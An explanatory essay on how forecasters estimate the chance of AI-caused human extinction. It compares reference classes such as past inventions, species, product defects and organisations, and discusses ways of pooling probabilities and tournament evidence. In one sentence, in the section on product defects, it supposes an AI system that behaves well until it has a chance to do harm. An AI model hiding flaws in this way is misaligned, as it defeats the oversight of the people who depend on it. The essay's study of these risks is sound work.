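| What he counted | Number | Chance of extinction | Rate the record nearly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
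| Broad categories of threatening inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Past inventions that would have seemed threatening by today's standards | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

For the last row, he worked out the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and applied that share to the past. The final column shows the true rate above which a record without extinctions would have less than a 1% chance. Even this cautious use of the record depends on the count, because 81 safe inventions are strong evidence against a 40% risk per invention, while nine are only just enough to reject it at roughly the 1% level.

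Much of the difference between 0.6% and 5% comes from the prior, which gives the first threatening invention a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the prior were instead equivalent to having seen one extinction in 300 inventions, the estimates would be 0.26% for 81 inventions and 0.32% for nine. Freitas-Groff thought his figures were too high because they ignore humanity's long survival, and suggested treating them as upper bounds.

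These estimates could be too low, however, because most of the inventions on such a list could never have killed everyone, however alarming they looked, and so shouldn't count as exposure. Someone who thought that no invention before the atomic bomb could have killed everyone would start the list in 1945. If only three inventions remained, the formula would give 12.5%.

### Known threats, defective products and current AI

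The class of known extinction threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff argued that most people believe in AI risk because of an argument, and that other threats backed by plausible arguments show how likely extinction usually turns out to be. His highest figure was for bioterrorism. If deaths follow a certain power law, about one attack in 90,000 would kill 8 billion people, so one attack a year gives a 0.056% risk of extinction over 50 years. The average for the class is a tenth of that.

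These numbers come from physics or from extending a curve far beyond the data, as Steinhardt did with past catastrophes, rather than from how often extinctions have happened. Freitas-Groff also left out estimates based on intuition, including the philosopher Toby Ord's for several man-made risks, so the class favors threats that scientists can model. He expected the class's figures to be too low for AGI, because killing every human is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues a goal.

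The start date matters here too. A separate table of natural risks gives three estimates of the yearly chance of extinction for the same surviving lineage: 1 in 400,000 counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, 1 in a million counting from our split from the Neanderthals, and about 1 in 7 million counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

Base rates for product defects depend on how serious a defect must be to count. Within 50 years of production, 59% of car models had a recall of some kind, and 8% had one that involved a risk of death. Among drugs that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety problem after reaching the market, but companies withdrew only 1.4%. Freitas-Groff put the chance of dying from a defect in meat at about 1 in 5 billion. A recall seems far too mild to stand for extinction, unless any serious flaw in a superhuman system would kill everyone.

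Recall rates also depend on what a society tolerates. The share of cars with reported defects has risen over the decades, which Freitas-Groff attributes to greater concern for safety. A forecaster who started the count earlier would find fewer reported defects, even though older cars were more dangerous. The estimates for 10 and 50 years are the same because nearly all known defects are found in the first ten years. A flaw in an AI system might stay hidden much longer if the system behaved well until it had a chance to do harm.

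For current AI, Freitas-Groff used the AI Incident Database, whose earliest incidents date from 1982. He fitted several standard curves to the numbers of deaths and extended them to 8 billion. Most gave a chance of zero, and the highest gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he warned readers not to trust the results. (His summary also lists a 50-year maximum of 0.1%, which seems to be the ten-year figure copied by mistake. The yearly rate implies 0.5%.)

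He had similar trouble choosing a unit of exposure. The database defines a "critical" incident as one that kills or nearly kills many people, or causes serious national or global disruption. Such incidents involved 0.03% of all AI companies founded since 1982 but 11% of the major ones, a more than three hundredfold difference that comes entirely from which companies he counted.

### Governments and companies

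Some people describe governments and companies as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they can do things that no individual could plan or carry out alone. Freitas-Groff measured how much these organisations control. Government spending was 44% of American economic output, companies held more than half of the world's assets, and 99.9% of people were citizens of some state. The average across his measures was 40%. His 50-year estimate for AGI was half that, or 20%, because he gave half the weight to a slower timescale on which AGI takes over nothing in that period.

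He did not estimate the probability of extinction from this class. He considered using the projected disappearance of 90% of minority languages, or the fall in self-employment from nearly everyone before the Industrial Revolution to 10% of Americans today, but most of the people involved had joined a larger group rather than died.

Companies and governments are a useful comparison because they are powerful agents that people created and don't fully control. The comparison is limited because they are made of people. A company can't outlive all its workers and customers, and citizens often hand resources to a government willingly. The data also come from a single recent period. Governments spent a much smaller share of national income in 1800, so the same reference class would have given a much lower figure then.

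### Is any of these classes close enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nothing in the past resembles AI-caused extinction closely enough to justify a probability estimate. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but say some are better than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. The chance of Greece leaving the euro is harder to estimate, since its exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. They consider the chance of extinction from AI much harder still to estimate.

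Others have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main uncertainties are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these classes provides evidence about either.

They contrast AI with asteroids. No human has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have data on thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics applies to both. For AI, the unknowns include technical progress and how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

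Their conclusion is limited to policy. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and think companies may find it helpful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number without a sound basis doesn't provide one. One reader replied that uncertainty could support either side. The essay also states that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the risk can't be estimated. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions, which is a political judgment rather than an empirical one.

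Freitas-Groff had already answered a milder form of the objection, that people just cite rival reference classes against each other. He agreed that there are many classes to choose from but still thought comparing them was useful. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and a list shows which class someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low figure. Only the human effect on megafauna gave him an extinction risk well above 50%.

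The last of these points holds up best. If a forecaster says that doom is nearly certain, it helps to know that the record of inventions does not support this and that the forecaster must be relying on the megafauna or on arguments about AI itself. The spread is less informative, because it depends on what Freitas-Groff put on the list. Of his 17 estimates for species, 14 are largely based on the same case, because they take the extinctions that humans have caused or may soon cause and divide them by different numbers.

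Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these reference classes can't support a precise figure for extinction. Their objection is weaker for less severe harms. For an accident that kills 50 people, industrial failures and AI's own record provide cases that differ from it in degree, so a regulator could defend a rough estimate.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the same two authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet but attaches no probability to the comparison. By "normal" it means that AI is a tool people can keep under control. The term allows for large effects, since electricity and the internet both changed the world. The essay argues that treating AI as a separate species is a mistake, and so rejects the reference class that gave Freitas-Groff his highest estimates.

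"AI as Normal Technology" bases its main prediction, that AI will transform the economy over decades, on the history of earlier technologies. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations then adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage limits how fast the transformation can happen. If that is right, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond, as they did with earlier technologies.

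AI has advanced quickly since then, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff, but they now take recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research) seriously and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

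AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees, predicting that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that limits drawn from earlier technologies stop applying. On that view, AI belongs in the class of normal technologies now but will leave it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raises a different doubt, that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet was.

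Another reply, the LessWrong post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), accepts the comparison but disputes that it is comforting, because the two largest technological revolutions harmed most of the people who lived through them. Farming produced more food but also caused roughly 10,000 years of worse health and shorter lives. Industrial towns in nineteenth-century Britain had high death rates, especially among children, until sanitation improved. Vaccines and clean water did good from the start, but the post argues that technologies that change production or give some groups more power tend to benefit the powerful first.

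Both of these revolutions look like great successes today, but they would have looked like failures in a study that ended after the first few generations. The post's author expects something similar for AI, even if the long-term outcome is good, and gives 2 to 1 odds that people would later agree there had been a clearly harmful period.

The evidence is weak. The author asked ChatGPT for a list of the largest transformations, then asked whether each had hurt people at first, a question the author calls leading. One commenter pointed out that large cities had been deadly since Roman times, so industry wasn't responsible for all the harm. The author also admits that there are very few cases and that the emergence of a smarter species might be the better reference class.

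Even if the history is right, it shows widespread harm rather than sudden catastrophe. Malnutrition over thousands of years wouldn't meet a threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The post does undermine the inference that a "normal" technology must be safe, but it gives no rate for the kind of event the tournament forecasters considered.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

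The debate over whether to use such comparisons for AI at all predates all of these estimates. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might change the world, in a series of posts later published as a book. Hanson proposed an outside view based on the few occasions when growth had sped up dramatically. The last column of the table compares each doubling time with the one before.

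| Period of growth | Began | Doubling time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | n/a |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 270 times |
| Industry | 1730 | 15 years (58 at first) | 57 times |

Hanson expected the next period to have a doubling time of one or two weeks. Dividing 15 years by the speedups in the table gives 3 to 14 weeks, which is longer but still remarkably short. He also warned that experts would offer reasons why the next change was an exception, partly because detailed arguments let them show off their knowledge.

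Yudkowsky's reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, objected to that warning more than to the forecast. The outside view had gained its reputation from experiments on everyday planning. Japanese students, for example, expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before, so that answer would have been a better forecast than their plans.

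Yudkowsky accepted predicting from past cases when the subject was student essays, because the past essays are numerous and resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. That isn't true of brains, farms and self-improving software. Hanson's table also changes what it measures, from the size of brains in the first row to the number of people in the second and the size of the economy in the last. The method's success with homework is therefore no reason to ignore arguments about how AI works.

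Yudkowsky also showed how easily the reference class can be changed. Another LessWrong writer had classed belief in a technological singularity with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play "reference class tennis", he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that forecasters who expect continuity will look foolish. Each class implies a different future, and whichever future arrives will make one class seem the obvious choice in hindsight. He suspected that people usually settle on a conclusion and then search for a class to support it.

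In the comments, Hanson answered that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than on one projection, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions. Hanson thought outside and inside views differed in degree. An outside view relies on features that are easy to observe and have proved useful in many settings, while an inside view needs longer chains of reasoning about hidden features. He asked what track record the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" had in making predictions. The challenge was fair, because people can also build a detailed theory of AI to reach a conclusion they already hold.

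Hanson and Yudkowsky then disagreed about aliens in a way that bears on start dates. Hanson thought the natural guide to meeting aliens was the history of contact between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extrapolate from that history, in which contacts had become more peaceful as technology improved, and expect very peaceful aliens. Both used the same reference class, but choosing it didn't settle whether to treat its rate as constant, as Hanson did, or to extend a trend, as Yudkowsky did.

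A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* complained that four periods of growth were too few, because multicellular life and perhaps the internet could count as well. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether there have been 81 dangerous inventions or nine. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reports that someone told him we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there have been many similar cases.

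### What would make one class better than another?

One way to justify a comparison is to identify a shared causal mechanism. If the same process produced the earlier cases and would produce the next one, the forecaster knows which differences between them matter. Past asteroid impacts meet this test as a guide to future impacts. Failures in ordinary software partly meet it as a guide to similar accidents in which someone relies on a faulty AI system.

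Loss of control is harder to match to a reference class. The danger comes from something that pursues its own aims, which earlier inventions never did, so the closest classes are species and organisations. But both lack an important part of the mechanism, because nobody designed early humans to serve other species or could switch them off, and companies need people to operate.

*The Outside View isn't magic*, another LessWrong post, recommends ending reference class tennis by finding a model with enough variables and data that nobody has to choose a class. The advice is sound but hard to follow for AI, because the data for such a model are missing. The post also notes that some trends are reliable without a known mechanism. Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, continued through several changes of technology, and nobody has fully explained why.

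That suggests a second test, whether a class has predicted cases that the forecaster didn't use to build it. Hanson's periods of growth can be tested this way by using earlier periods to predict later ones. Extrapolating from the first speedup would have given a doubling time of about 1,600 years for farming, and the true figure was 860. Extrapolating from the first two would have given between three and six years for industry, where the true figure was 58 at the start and is 15 today. These forecasts would have been right that growth would become much faster, but wrong about the doubling time by a factor of two to five, or more if the early industrial figure is the fairer comparison. Two such rough successes are weak support for a third forecast.

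The primate class gives a worse forecast. Someone who had seen 449 primate species, none of which had wiped out other animals, and used Freitas-Groff's prior would have given the next species a 0.11% chance of doing so. The next species was humans, and we did wipe out other animals. A single failure doesn't refute a forecast of 1 in 900, but this one involved the same feature that makes people worry about AGI, an unusually large gain in intelligence. Giving all 449 earlier species equal weight in the forecast assumes that this feature doesn't matter much.

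The view of AI as a normal technology makes predictions that people can check sooner. It implies that AI will spread through organisations slowly even as its abilities grow, and that open-ended work will remain much harder to automate than tasks whose results a computer can check. The tests that Kapoor and colleagues plan could produce evidence against this view within a few years. But they would test its account of how fast AI changes the world, which is a separate question from whether AI causes a catastrophe. An AI system that spreads slowly could still help someone start an epidemic, and a rapid takeoff might not kill anyone.

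## How forecasters combine competing base rates

Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction within 50 years ranges from 0.005% to 6.7%, depending on the reference class. Forecasters faced with such a range usually combine the classes instead of picking one. Courses teach them to list several reference classes, take a rate from each, weight the rates by how relevant the classes are and how much they overlap, and then adjust for the details of the case.

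Steinhardt, who compiled the list of historical catastrophes, teaches such a course. One of its examples is the question of whether the book *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in the week of November 21. It had been number one the week before and number seven the week before that. Steinhardt copied six weeks of rankings and found four classes of books to compare *Will* with.

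| Books counted | In the top three a week later | Rate | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top three | 5 of 15 | 33% | 51% |
| Number one | 1 of 5 | 20% | 26% |
| In the top three, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 4 | 25% | 18% |
| Number one, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 2 | 50% | 5% |

The weights come from a rule that Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* by treating each base rate as the true probability plus an error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the combined estimate is most accurate when each rate's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. A reference class with twice the typical error of another therefore gets a quarter of its weight.

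For the book, the error has two sources. The class may differ from *Will* in ways that matter, and it may contain too few cases to give a stable rate. Steinhardt guessed the size of the first and calculated the second, so the squared error is

(guessed error from dissimilarity)² + rate × (1 − rate) ÷ (number of cases − 1).

For the broadest class, this is 0.1² + 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 14, or 0.026. For the narrowest class, the one most like *Will*, it is 0.07² + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.255, so that class gets only 5% of the weight. Steinhardt also raised the broadest class's 33% to 43%, because a number-one book should do better than the average book in the top three. The weighted average is then 34%.

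Every number-one book is also a top-three book, so the two classes overlap. Steinhardt therefore gave the second class less weight, which changed the forecast slightly, to 36%. Another member of the course staff then noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that readers especially liked this one. That person's forecast was well above 50%, and it was right, so these details about the book mattered more than how the classes were weighted.

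Overlap between classes can also put the best combined estimate outside the range of their rates. Suppose two classes give 10% and 16%, the second has twice the typical error, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then 133% and −33%, and the combined estimate is 8%, below both rates. The errors are usually in the same direction and the second is usually larger, so a higher second rate suggests that both are too high. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan call negative weights somewhat odd, and in practice Steinhardt uses less extreme weights, closer to 1 ÷ (typical error).

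For an AI catastrophe, the weights depend almost entirely on the guess about dissimilarity. Nobody can measure how far the extinction rate of past inventions is from that of AGI, so forecasters have to guess this difference before the formula can give exact weights.

Forecasters' last step is to adjust the base rate for the specific case. The Metaculus forecaster Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, advises staying close to the base rate unless the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, annual inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was about 20% or zero, depending on the start date. Beck admits to having missed the surge in inflation that followed by sticking too closely to base rates, and presents it as a case for moving away from them, but the 73-year record would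 have given a better forecast than the 30-year one.

### Models come before weights

The superforecaster David Manheim argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that picking sensible reference classes requires a model of how the world works. His main example is Tesla's share price in 2020. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but that range was useless as a guide because the price was now $1,800. Comparing Tesla with all companies, or with other carmakers, was no better.

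If prices move like a random walk, the useful base rate is how much they usually move, rather than their past levels. Manheim says that once a forecaster has that model, the choice between reasonable reference classes matters much less. In a forecasting tournament, he took his price forecasts almost directly from the options market and easily beat superforecasters who had built their own models from past prices.

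One reader, who had asked how to judge a reference class, thought the essay left the problem unsolved and offered $100 for a solution. Another thought that the real issue was how to weight the classes, and that this was hard because the list of possible classes is endless. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but were not the right answer.

His argument applies well to AI. Someone who sees AI as a tool will list inventions and industrial accidents, while someone who sees it as an agent with its own aims will list species and organisations. Averaging the base rates from the two lists doesn't test whether either view of AI is right.

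But forecasters have little evidence for testing a model of AI catastrophe, whereas investors can check the random walk against an enormous number of past prices. Manheim also warns that a more elaborate model can make forecasts worse. Some people who forecast COVID deaths replaced a rough trend with an epidemic model, ran it 100 times and got a narrow range of outcomes. The model's assumptions failed when schools reopened or people became more careful. Manheim advises consulting several models, which still leaves the forecaster with several numbers to combine.

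### Two ways to average probabilities

Pooling combines several probability estimates into one. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

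If two estimates are 10% and 0.01%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean of their odds (0.111 and 0.0001) is 0.0033, which gives a pooled probability of 0.33%.

| Estimates pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 10%, 0.01% and 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.10% |
| 10% and 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| 10% and 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Freitas-Groff's 50-year extinction classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

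In the last row, the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of 125. The order of the steps also matters. For example, starting from the five rounded averages in Freitas-Groff's summary gives 2.6% and 0.47%. Averaging within a class first hides its smallest estimates, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to those small values.

The arithmetic mean is correct when the estimates come from rival accounts of the world, exactly one of which is true. If a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to belong to a class of things that cause a catastrophe 10% of the time or to a class that does so 0.01% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is half of 10% plus half of 0.01%, or about 5%. Davidson averaged over start dates this way. The drawback is that one high estimate dominates the average. With five classes, the average is at least a fifth of the highest estimate, however implausible that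 estimate is, unless the forecaster gives it less weight.

The geometric mean makes more sense when the estimates are rough measurements of a single quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether forecasters pool before or after updating. For example, if the evidence triples the odds, two people at 10% and 0.01% move to 25% and 0.03%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.99%. Pooling first and then tripling the odds also gives 0.99%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 12.5% and pooling first gives 13.6%.

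This apparent flaw in the arithmetic mean disappears if the forecaster also updates the weights. The evidence was more probable on the 10% account than on the other, so the 10% account's weight should rise from 50% to 55%. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then also 13.6%.

A single zero makes the geometric mean of a whole pool zero, and most of the curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to AI incidents gave no chance of extinction at all. A forecaster can drop the zeros, which biases the result upward, or replace each with a small number. But the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. Pooling 10% with one in 10,000 gives 0.33%, while pooling it with one in a million gives 0.03%. Forecasters can't use the record to choose between those replacements, so the result depends on their prior. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases.

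### Are reference classes like people?

Statisticians developed these rules mostly for pooling people's opinions. A person who gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe is estimating the chance of that event and has normally considered several kinds of evidence. A reference class instead gives the rate of a different kind of event. The extinction rate among primate species, for example, becomes an estimate for AI only when somebody corrects for the differences between the two cases, as Steinhardt did for the book.

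People are also easier to count than reference classes, because a forecaster can split one class into two, for example by separating electrical inventions from mechanical ones. If both halves have a rate of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls from 5% to 3.3% and the geometric mean falls from 0.33% to 0.10% (second row of the table), even though nothing about the world has changed. Weights can correct this, but only if the forecaster notices that the halves belong together.

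Different forecasters may also know different things, so tournament organisers often push their pooled forecast further from 50%. Applying this adjustment to low base rates pushes the result toward zero even when the reference classes share many of their cases. Thorn's formula for overlapping classes has the same drawback.

For combining reference classes, the arithmetic mean is usually easier to defend than the geometric mean, because the forecaster is mostly unsure which class AI belongs to. This applies especially to start dates, because the process that generates catastrophes either changed in 2022 or didn't, and a geometric mean of the two rates describes neither possibility. In the arithmetic mean, each weight is the probability that a given account is true, and some weight should go to the possibility that none of them is.

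### Do forecasters who use comparison classes do better?

The best data on this question come from tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored, in which people forecast events such as elections and missile tests and often wrote down their reasons. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to recognize when a rationale used a comparison class (another name for a reference class). The program learned from pairs of rationales on the same question, one with a comparison class and one without, then scored every rationale from 0 to 1.

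Among 485 online workers who forecast events in 2019, those with higher average scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015, the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature the researchers measured. The scores therefore account for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy (the squares of the correlations).

Both results are correlational. People who mention comparison classes may just be more careful, and among the online workers the score rose strongly with the length of the rationale. But length alone predicted accuracy less well than the score did, with a correlation of 0.12.

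Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score the rationales for 55,463 forecasts on 60 patterns of reasoning. They preregistered their main hypotheses, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward, but the study is still correlational. It also reuses the Good Judgment Project's data, so it isn't an independent replication.

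The older comparison-class score had a correlation of 0.28 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but at most 0.03 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Chance explains part of that difference, since a good forecast of 10% still looks bad one time in ten. The language model classified only 19% of rationales as using statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, and 77% as using causal reasoning. Relying on the inside view was among the strongest signs of a weak forecaster.

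The Good Judgment Project also ran randomised trials. In its first year, it assigned 2,400 people to different kinds of training and teamwork. The probability training covered how to build reference classes, average several predictions and avoid common biases. A later version had ten items, starting with reference classes. A 2016 analysis of the trials found that the training made people's forecasts more accurate.

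But the trials tested the whole course, so they don't isolate the effect of comparison classes. In the same analysis, people who reported using comparison classes more often also did better, but this is a correlation and relies on self-reports. In the project's fourth year, those reports correlated at only 0.29 with the use that the 2022 program detected in the same people's rationales.

| Evidence | Kind | Result |
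|---|---|---|
| Karvetski and colleagues, 2019 tournament | Correlational | 0.18 |
| Karvetski and colleagues, Good Judgment Project | Correlational | 0.32 |
| Karvetski and colleagues, 2026 study | Correlational | 0.28 per forecaster |
| Good Judgment Project training | Randomised | Training helped, but it taught many skills at once |

The 2022 paper estimates the effect of training at about 0.09 standard deviations, half the effect of working in a team. That estimate covers only people who made at least ten forecasts with written reasons (69 in the first year), so random assignment protects it less against bias.

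All of this evidence comes from questions that closed within about a year and usually had many precedents. It supports starting from a comparison class when there is a good one, but it doesn't test what happens when the classes disagree by a factor of a thousand.

### What forecasters said about AI catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the practice to much harder questions. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, first forecast alone and then revised their forecasts in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

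The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

A third way to pool forecasts is to take their median. The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, so it would not change if someone at 12% moved to 99%. Pooling the two medians gives 1.7% with the arithmetic mean and 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds. The two results are close because the medians differ only by a factor of eight.

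Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. They were using past AI booms as their reference class, with a start date several decades back.

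Selection may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. Forecasters who work with probabilities should be less easily swayed by wording, but the tournament didn't test this.

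In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Pooling these two figures gives 10% with the arithmetic mean but 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a set of the panel's questions about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Steinhardt's allowance for AI, at the same threshold and over about the same period, was five times the experts' 2050 estimate.

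Another panel, which the University of Queensland (2026) reported in June, produced much higher figures. Its experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and thought that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. But a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The other panel's threshold was more than 800 times as many deaths. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

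### Do misses on AI progress discredit the base rates?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, including on four measures of AI progress.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
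| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Later forecasts had the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

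A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable parts of their own scenario, which predicted very rapid progress, was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

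Todd attributes his errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so a 2024 start date would have made his forecasts more accurate. He says they improved once he corrected this.

The misses count against using AI's long history of slow progress and disappointment as a guide to the next few years, but not against every use of the outside view. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple outside-view rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The set of questions made these rules hard to beat, though, because many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

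A forecast of catastrophe also depends on much more than the speed of AI progress. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress, then by their own reasoning their forecast should rise to about 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%.

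The experts were closer on AI, which gives some reason to trust them more about it. But they also expected faster progress in green technology, and were less accurate there than the superforecasters. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who had done well on the short-range questions held no consistent view about long-term risk. On this evidence, estimates that assume slow AI progress should go up, but it remains unclear whether 0.38% or 3% was the better starting point.

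### What a track record can show about rare events

According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and since September the Forecasting Research Institute has published the AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risks. Alexander considers it an open problem how far this success carries over to unusual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that no realistic track record could show which forecasters overestimate the probability of very rare events.

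In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of seeing that in their scores.

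They consider two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Only a share ε of the events have a true probability below the floor, so the forecasters differ on only 1% of them.
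2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to ε² and ε³.
3. Chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of about √(0.1 ÷ N). For F's advantage to stand out from that error, N has to be on the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴ with the logarithmic score and 1 ÷ ε⁶ with the Brier score.

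That comes to about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, both more than anyone will ever make.

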